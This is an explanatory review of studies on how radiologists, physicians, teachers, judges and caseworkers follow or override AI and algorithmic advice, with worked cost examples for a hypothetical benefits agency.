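Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers than those without it, with 44 percent fewer readings, and called back hardly any more healthy women. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always good, but the radiologists using AI did not find more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless.

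Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, are a better test of what screening misses. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12 percent fewer of them with AI. The difference could be chance, since the plausible range ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, but that range excludes the 20 percent increase the researchers had decided in advance to rule out. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for double reading.

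The trial had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so its result does not contradict the meta-analyses. It shows that radiologists with AI beat two radiologists without AI, but not that they beat the AI alone.

The contrast with the radiology experiment is harder to explain. The Swedish radiologists got advice from the AI too, so the difference can't simply be that AI works when it allocates cases and fails when it gives advice. Allocation explains the drop in workload, but it cannot easily explain the additional cancers found, since most women had their scans read by one radiologist instead of two. The scores and marks probably helped. A mark on an image is also easier to use than a probability, because a radiologist can look at the spot again and see whether anything is there, without having to weigh one number against another.

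The radiologists also continued to use their own judgment. They were instructed to call back women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was obviously false, but they called back only 39 percent of these women. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading mammograms. The trial used one AI product in one country, where radiologists call back few women, so a programme with less experienced readers or a different product might not do as well.

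The agency could copy the design by having one officer decide most claims and two decide the riskiest. Officers would read a bank statement themselves before seeing which line the AI had flagged as suspicious.

### What accuracy leaves out

On the agency's figures, it should refuse some claims automatically. If the AI gives a claim a 97 percent chance of being improper, refusing it automatically costs €120 on average, while sending it to an officer who catches only half of such claims costs €974. The law would usually prevent automatic refusal, and the agency would have a reason to hesitate even if it didn't. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation even where the AI is better.

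Of every 100 people the agency refused this way, three would have valid claims. If the agency knows only the AI's probability, it can at most tell them that claims like theirs are usually improper. That is a fact about other people's claims, so it gives a claimant nothing to contest.

Claimants seldom need reasons when the agency pays their claims, so the agency could automate only the low end of the scale, letting the AI pay claims below 11 percent and sending the rest to officers. This would cost more than following the calculation, but perhaps not much more, because an officer who knows why the AI flagged a claim and asks the claimant about it should catch more than half of the improper ones.

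Accuracy figures also don't show which cases the errors fall on. Suppose the AI settles 8,000 claims with 98 percent accuracy, so it makes 160 errors. If 20 officers had made those 160 errors, most would be unrelated slips. The AI might instead repeat one mistake, such as treating a seasonal worker's best month as typical of the whole year. If 200 of the claims come from seasonal workers and it gets 120 of those wrong, its error rate is 60 percent for that group and about 0.5 percent for everyone else.

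Selective automation makes this kind of error hard to notice. The AI's stated confidence of 98 percent matches its average accuracy, so the system looks well calibrated. It is just as confident about seasonal workers as about anyone else, so it passes none of their claims to an officer. A seasonal worker who applies again will get the same wrong answer, whereas if people decided the claims, a second application might reach an officer who read the payslips properly. The agency should check calibration separately for each kind of claimant and have officers decide a random sample of the claims the AI is sure about.

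Repeated errors have the advantage that an institution can correct them together. Once an officer discovers the error affecting seasonal workers, the agency can search its records, find all 120 people and pay them. It could not find everyone affected this way if 20 officers had made unrelated mistakes.

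## When people follow wrong advice

Some of the advice an agency's officers see will be wrong, however the agency divides its cases. Researchers have measured how often people follow wrong advice, usually by planting the errors themselves. The reported losses range from modest to severe, partly because the experiments compared different things.

### Two experiments with large losses

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues became a standard warning about AI in radiology. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, using the usual categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when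 it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

The radiologists saw a suggestion every time, so the drop reflects both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. If the inexperienced readers would have been right 60 percent of the time alone, good suggestions added 20 points and bad ones subtracted 40. If they would have been right 40 percent of the time alone, good suggestions added 40 points and bad ones subtracted 20. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed this experiment and other research on AI and clinical reasoning, and concluded that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large the effects are.

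Radiologists in 2023 may have known little about how AI fails, and trained users might do better. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

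Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent and the other group 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1 percent of cases in the group with flawed advice and 90.5 percent in the other group.

Only three of the six cases contained an error. If the errors did not affect the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Twenty hours of training therefore did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The training may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have lost more, but the trial included none to compare.

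### Whether the source matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source does similar harm. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken note from a colleague may also be misled, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot test this objection because both groups got their advice from an AI.

To test the objection, researchers would need a group that saw the same wrong recommendations but believed a colleague had written them. If this group lost as many points as the AI group, the objection would be right. If it lost fewer, people would be deferring more to the AI than to a colleague. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system would also want a group that got no recommendations. Physicians with flawed advice did worse than those with perfect advice, but nobody knows whether they did worse than they would have alone.

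*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. The exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, or one correct answer and deserved 2, which made it too lenient.

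The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. When the suggested mark was too harsh, the average distance was 1.39 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 if it came from the AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label added 0.30 points to this distance, or 22 percent of the average for a colleague's suggestion.

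The suggested mark was three points too low. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and the AI label made that moderate error somewhat larger. The 22 percent figure does not mean that 22 percent fewer teachers corrected the AI, or that teachers missed 22 percent more errors.

When the suggested mark was too lenient, the average distance was 1.94 points with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the AI label had as large an effect here as it did on harsh marks. However, an analysis of all the teachers together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

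The reason is less clear. One of the researchers says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness in an AI as competence. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73 percent of the label's effect on harsh marks. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations, and gave these ratings after marking the work. Goulas and colleagues treat the explanation as suggestive.

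A military experiment found even less difference between human and AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. Some were told that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst.

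Both groups changed their answers slightly more often in response to the AI, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 702 people were part of a survey of 9,000 adults, and in that larger sample the kind of adviser had a significant effect.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu therefore seem to be mostly right. People may defer a little more to an AI, but they also follow plenty of wrong advice from other people. This should only partly reassure an institution, because a colleague gives an opinion occasionally, while an AI system may advise on every case and make the same mistake each time.

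### How far AI moves people who have already decided

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the pathologists described earlier gave up a correct estimate 38 times when the AI was wrong. They estimated the share of tumour cells in two rounds of 20 images, first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's figure. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells for a type of DNA test.

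The paper's 7 percent rate of automation bias is those 38 changes divided by all 560 estimates made with AI, not by the number of correct judgments the experts began with. This error could occur only when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so the rate among those cases would be higher.

But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People who estimate the same thing twice, weeks apart, do not always give the same answer. An expert who first said 24 percent might later say 27. The experiment had no group that made both estimates without AI, so it could not show how often this happens.

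Rosbach and colleagues also looked at how far the experts moved their estimates. On average, experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight (0.44) as their own earlier estimate (0.55). Averaging two equally good estimates is sensible, and the experts' average error fell when they had AI. But they also moved towards the AI's figure when it was worse than their own, although not as far.

Without first judgments like these, the rate of agreement is a poor measure of the AI's influence. Suppose the benefits agency's officers are right on 85 percent of claims without AI, the AI is right on 90 percent, and their errors are independent. The officers and the AI will both be right on 76.5 percent of claims and both wrong on 1.5 percent, so they will agree on 78 percent even if the officers never look at the AI's answer.

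*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81 percent of cases. The AI's influence, meaning its capacity to change a clinician's mind, varied considerably between the studies. The paper's index of influence was highest for X-rays, at 0.27.

In the MRI study, the main problem was that clinicians kept their own wrong answers. Campagner and colleagues compare the odds of a clinician wrongly keeping an answer with the odds of rightly switching to the AI's. The ratio for MRI was 6.94, where 1 would mean the two were equally common. A hospital that saw only a high rate of agreement might have warned these clinicians against trusting the AI too much, and that warning would probably have made the problem worse.

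### Physicians who did not learn from results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether people who use a system for long enough notice when its advice does not match what happens. Physicians recruited online each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

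The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 percent of the others. On average, about 13 of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label went untreated, and six or seven more of them would have recovered with the drug.

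Afterwards the physicians rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They gave it 51 for the patients labelled less sensitive and 69.5 for the others.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 percent of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the right answer was zero for both.

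The physicians reasonably followed the labels at first, since they had no other information, but doing so made it harder to discover that the labels were wrong. A physician in the second experiment gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and saw about 16 of them recover. That left only about seven untreated, too few to show clearly that patients did just as well without the drug.

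The disease was invented, so the physicians could not use their medical knowledge, and in practice doctors would see a patient's history as well as a label. The physicians also had no reason to think that the AI was experimental. The pattern may have little to do with AI. In an earlier experiment by Vinas and colleagues, members of the public made the same mistakes with the same kind of labels, though participants were not told that the labels came from an AI. People seem to have trouble unlearning a classification once they have acted on it, whoever made it.

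### What raises and lowers deference

Expertise in the task has the most consistent support as a protection against following wrong advice, but the protection is only partial. In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of experienced radiologists less than that of inexperienced ones, though even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Among the pathologists, those with more years in the field gave the AI's figure less weight, although only two of the 28 had worked for less than five years.

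The cadets also followed wrong advice less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier aircraft, which participants could identify from what they saw. When the AI was wrong about one of these, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. (The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent that also appear in the paper are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.)

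Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. In the practice rounds they were right 77 percent of the time. The public were right 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a rough measure of skill. The surveys were also three years apart, in 2022 for the public and 2025 for the cadets.

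The cadets were no more willing than the public to accept correct advice. In both groups, people received correct advice and did not switch their answer in about 45 percent of the easier trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count these trials as algorithm aversion, but judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the AI's. Those people had no reason to switch, so real aversion was probably much less common.

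General education and confidence with technology do not seem to protect people in the same way. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. It had no clear effect on those who were older, had no postgraduate degree or felt less confident. Monash Business School's interpretation is that the most capable users are the most likely to defer. The paper's claim is more cautious because the estimates for some of these groups overlap. Years of teaching experience made no clear difference.

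Attitudes to AI are also a poor guide to who will follow wrong advice, so an agency could not rely on a questionnaire to pick its reviewers. The physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how closely they followed the labels, and neither trust in AI nor knowledge of it predicted who followed wrong advice about aircraft. However, in an experiment with many more participants, Beck and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of AI let more errors through.

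The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists a ten-second countdown for half the images. The pathologists followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the countdown made them move further towards the AI's figure in general. When they followed it to the wrong side, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Each average is based on 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one earlier study that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another that found less.

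A countdown also differs from the pressure in a busy office, where work piles up and people choose which cases to rush. An officer with 60 claims to finish by five o'clock might check the first 40 properly and accept the AI's answer on the rest.

Early experience of the system probably matters, but few of these experiments tested it. Every radiologist in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, so we can't tell whether a bad start would have made them more careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that finding holds, a system that performs well for its first six months may leave staff less prepared for its first serious mistake.

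What people hear about a system can affect them before they use it. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way. The advice was right or wrong at random, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, but a vendor's unsupported assurance could have the same effect on an agency's officers.

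People also miss small errors more often than large ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 29 percent of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41 percent of those wrong by three and 55 percent of those wrong by four. Overall, they caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They noticed more often when the AI had reported something that was not there (51 percent) than when it had missed something (40 percent).

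This result is plausible, since a larger error is further from what the expert would have said. But it concerns the size of the error, not the effort needed to check it. The Greek teachers had a list of correct and incorrect answers in front of them and still corrected only part of the error, so easy checking helps only if people act on what they find.

### From planted errors to ordinary work

An experimenter who wants to observe many mistakes in an hour has to plant many. The AI advice in these experiments was therefore much worse than an institution would normally accept:

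| Experiment | Participants | How often the AI was wrong | Wrong AI advice compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 suggestions, after 10 correct ones | Right AI advice on other mammograms |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 cases | Right AI advice on the same cases |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | Every suggested mark | The same wrong mark from a colleague |
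| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About half the time | Cadets with the public, and AI with human advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half the images | The same expert's earlier estimate |
| Vinas and colleagues | 105 and 118 physicians | Every patient's label was meaningless | Patients with the opposite label |

The drop in physicians' average score depends on how often the AI is wrong. If flawed advice lowers their scores by 28 points on each case it affects, an AI that is wrong in half the cases lowers their average by 14 points. An AI that is wrong in one case in 20 would lower it by 1.4 points, provided physicians followed each error just as readily. The 14-point figure is therefore not a forecast of what would happen in a hospital.

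People may not follow each error just as readily, though. Participants who see an AI fail repeatedly may become suspicious, so the experiments may underestimate how often people would follow a rare mistake. Lyell and Coiera's finding about highly accurate systems suggests the same. But staff who work with a system for months may learn where it tends to go wrong, which nobody can do in six cases. Even then, this may not happen, given how little the physicians learned from 60 patients.

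Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher who plants a clinically significant error chooses one that a careful reader could catch, but a real system also makes trivial errors and errors that nobody could detect from the file. The experiment with pathologists is an exception because its AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. Most of the experiments also measure only commission errors. The aircraft experiment, for instance, could not show what people miss when an AI gives no advice.

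Officers at the benefits agency could follow a larger share of the AI's wrong advice and still harm fewer claimants. In the earlier example, the AI made 1,000 errors in 10,000 claims and officers followed 600 of them, an over-reliance rate of 60 percent. Suppose a better model makes only 100 errors, and officers, who rarely see it fail, follow 90 of them. The over-reliance rate rises to 90 percent, but the number of people who get a wrong decision because an officer followed bad advice falls from 600 to 90. The officers have become worse at catching errors, but claimants are better off, at least until the model starts making 1,000 errors again.

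## When people override the AI, and whether it helps

An officer who overrides the AI may be correcting its mistake or making a new one. Most institutions can count overrides from their logs, but the count does not show which ones were right. Researchers have tried to work that out for judges, hiring managers and child-welfare staff. They found that overrides ranged from harmful to clearly useful, and much of the difference seems to depend on what information people had that the algorithm lacked.

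### How to test an override

An override helps if it leads to a better result than following the recommendation would have. Suppose officers pay 100 claims that the AI flagged as improper, and an audit later finds that 60 were valid and 40 were improper. If wrongly stopping a valid claim costs €4,000 and making an improper payment costs €2,000, the overrides saved €240,000 and cost €80,000, so they helped as a group.

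The agency can run this test because a claim is valid or improper whatever the officer decides. In other settings, the decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was right. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody sees whether that person would have come to court. Likewise, if a manager turns down an applicant a hiring test recommended, nobody sees how that applicant would have done the job. Overrides in the other direction do leave a record, because a defendant who is free can miss a court date, so only a judge's lenient mistakes become visible.

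People also override the AI because they accept a different level of risk. A judge who thinks jail does great harm will release more defendants than the algorithm's designers intended. As a result, more released defendants will get into trouble, even if the judge ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does. To measure skill, researchers have to compare the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

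### What reviewers could save the agency

The vendor's system flagged 800 of the benefits agency's 1,000 improper claims and 900 of its 9,000 valid ones. Stopping every flagged claim would cost €4.0 million a year. Officers could instead review all 1,700 flags and overturn those they think are wrong. If they overturn a share *f* of the false flags and a share *t* of the true ones, the total cost in millions of euros is 0.4 + 3.6(1 − *f*) + 1.6*t*. The 0.4 is for the 200 improper claims the system missed.

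| Reviewers | False flags overturned | True flags overturned | Override rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | €4.0m |
| Inattentive | 10% | 2% | 6% | €3.67m |
| Overturning half at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | €3.0m |
| Attentive | 80% | 15% | 49% | €1.36m |

The attentive reviewers and those who override at random have nearly the same override rate, but the random ones cost the agency more than twice as much. A manager who set a target override rate of 50 percent could not tell from the rate alone which kind of reviewer was meeting it.

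Even reviewers who overturn flags at random save the agency €1 million compared with no review, because the agency loses money on the average flag. The agency therefore can't conclude that its reviewers are skilled just because costs fell after they started. It has to compare their savings with what it would save by overturning the same number of flags at random.

It also has to compare them with the alternatives. If reviewers overturn 15 percent of true flags, they must catch more than 60 percent of false flags for the AI and reviewers together to cost less than the €2.08 million for staff alone, and just over 62 percent to cost less than the €2.0 million for paying every claim. The inattentive reviewers catch far less than either percentage, although the agency could truthfully say that a person had checked every flag. None of these totals includes the reviewers' time.

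Given how the agency weighs keeping a wrong flag against overturning a correct one, an officer should overturn a flag whenever she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it is wrong.

### Bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate, using 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic city. The 62 judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain. The law allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so it was fairly clear what counted as a better decision. As in the New York bail study, the researchers used the results of lenient judges to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved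 if released.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, 2.4 more of every 100 people they released committed misconduct than under the algorithm. About 69 percent would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

The averages show how experienced judges did worse than chance. Of the defendants they released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again. Had they released everyone, an estimated 14.7 percent would have done so. The jailed defendants must therefore have been less risky on average than those released. Taken at face value, the figures imply that only about 9 percent of those in jail would have missed court or been arrested again, though the estimate behind this is imprecise.

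The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. This was probably more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues, for defendants with similar scores and records. They were no more experienced but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

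The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although both facts were weak predictors of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though such factors did predict misconduct.

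The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a homicide or other serious violent crime while out on bail, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate barely changed.

*Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI in the courts, treats the evidence about the better judges as suggestive because 62 is a small sample. The better judges were also more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, so some of their advantage may come from helping the people they released rather than from choosing whom to release.

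Judges also had little chance to learn anything new. They generally used the report to decide before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. The result is strong evidence against overrides based on a quick reading of a file, but weaker evidence about overrides by people who investigate a case.

### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs comparable to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants took an online test that rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire anyone they liked. The firms cared most about how long people stayed, because new workers spent weeks in paid training and half left within about 99 days.

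Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the applicants they chose from had similar scores. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

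At the firms that recorded output per hour, workers hired by managers who made more exceptions were no more productive. This is evidence against a reasonable defense of the exceptions, that managers were accepting people who would leave early but work faster. A more serious weakness is that the data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. The study also compares managers rather than individual hires, so some exceptions may have been good ones.

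### Screeners who caught wrong scores

Overrides worked much better at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, the system marked the call for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

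The county later discovered that a fault had given the tool some wrong data, often recording zero where a family did have a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. No ethics board would let researchers show staff wrong scores about real children, so the fault was a rare chance to see what people do with bad advice outside a laboratory.

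Staff took the tool's scores into account. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they chose more high-scoring calls and fewer low-scoring ones. Yet their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores on their screens. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those the tool had underrated and around 30 percent of the others. When a call should have been marked mandatory, a lower displayed score made them little less likely to investigate it.

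They were worse at overriding scores that were too high. Staff investigated 66 percent of all calls marked mandatory and 57 percent of those marked mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43 percent of the mistaken marks. Officers who caught only 43 percent of false flags would fall well short of the 60 percent the agency needs, though the comparison is rough because screeners also have to consider things the score leaves out, such as how many investigators are available.

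The corrected score is only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove staff were right. Better evidence comes from the social workers who visited the families. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, more than half of those the tool had underrated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others. Nobody visited the families whose calls staff screened out, so those decisions cannot be checked this way.

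Staff could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool's copy was not. They had also worked for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, and wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well. The tool gave no reasons for its scores. With an explanation, staff might have noticed the fault sooner, or might have trusted the explanation and stopped checking the records.

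The type of error probably matters as much as the staff's experience. A screener who opens the file can see that a family has five earlier reports and a score of 3, but a bail judge can't look up whether a defendant will come to court next month. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias has studied tasks whose answers people could in principle find out, while most research on algorithm aversion has studied forecasts. The agency's officers are closer to the screeners, because they can check whether a flag is right.

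### Overrides that serve another goal

A sentencing judge may disagree with a risk score without thinking it is inaccurate. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent felons, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a lenient recommendation. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

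The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Age explains part of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

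Whether those overrides helped depends on the purpose of criminal sentencing. People who care only about preventing crime will consider them mistakes, but people who think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will think the judges acted properly.

Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to jail young defendants, and that research like the New York bail study therefore exaggerates how badly judges predict. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this objection by measuring judges separately for defendants of different ages, races and education levels, and for more and less serious charges. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency toward young defendants can't explain poor choices among defendants of similar age.

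People may also follow or reject advice because of who will be blamed. Kentucky bail judges were already receiving risk ratings when a law in June 2011 added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone rated low or moderate risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the rating. In a revised version, Albright (2025) estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases.

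Leniency increased even for people who faced a minor charge and had no risk factors. The share of them who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent before the law. Judges can hardly have learned anything from the advice in these cases. Albright's explanation is that the advice protected them from blame, because if a defendant went on to commit a crime, the judge could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

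Upcoming elections seem to make judges less likely to override an AI's recommendation to detain. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed these recommendations much more often just before they stood for re-election, and soon returned to their usual rate. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A fall in overrides after a scandal therefore does not necessarily mean that an agency's staff have become better at using the AI.

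Kentucky's judges often departed from the risk tool's recommendations, even though the tool gave them cover for releasing defendants. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent, while full compliance would have raised it by 37 points.

### Who benefits from an override

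The same recommendation can help one group more than another if people override it unevenly. In the 2024 version of the Kentucky study, the advice to be lenient raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but the share of Black defendants by only 9.4. Before the law, Black and white defendants with these ratings avoided money bail at about the same rate. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants.

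Most of the racial gap arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants followed the advice less often for everyone, rather than because individual judges followed it for white defendants and ignored it for Black ones. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Albright suggests that leniency was politically riskier in counties with more Black defendants, but the study cannot separate this from other differences between rural and urban counties. The 2025 revision does not present the racial gap among its main findings.

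The benefits agency could produce the same kind of gap even if each officer treated similar claimants alike. If officers in one district usually overturn flags and officers in another seldom do, claimants in the second district will lose more valid claims. If more immigrants live in the second district, they will bear more of the loss. The agency would miss this gap if it checked only whether each officer was consistent.

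Individuals may also show *selective adherence*, a bias in which they follow advice when it fits a stereotype and reject it when it does not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in an experiment with 904 people in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the ethnic group of the person being assessed. This tendency did not differ significantly between predictions from an algorithm and those from a human expert.

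The effect did not appear when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the Dutch scandal over false accusations of welfare fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may also have differed from the earlier participants in other ways. None of the paper's three experiments found automation bias in the sense of people following an algorithm more readily than an equivalent human expert.

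The field evidence is just as mixed. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that screeners' overrides widened the gap between Black and white children. An institution can't assume either result, so it has to compare its own override rates by race for people with similar scores.

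### Distrust after a visible mistake

Some people override an algorithm because they have seen it fail. In five experiments published as *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants watch an algorithm, a human, both or neither make forecasts. One task was to predict how well students would do in a business degree. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

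People who had watched the algorithm work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human on average, because they had also seen it make mistakes. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found a partial remedy for people's reluctance to use imperfect algorithms. People were much more willing to use one if they could adjust its forecasts, and their own forecasts improved as a result. Letting people make small changes raised use about as much as letting them make larger ones, which suggests that they wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

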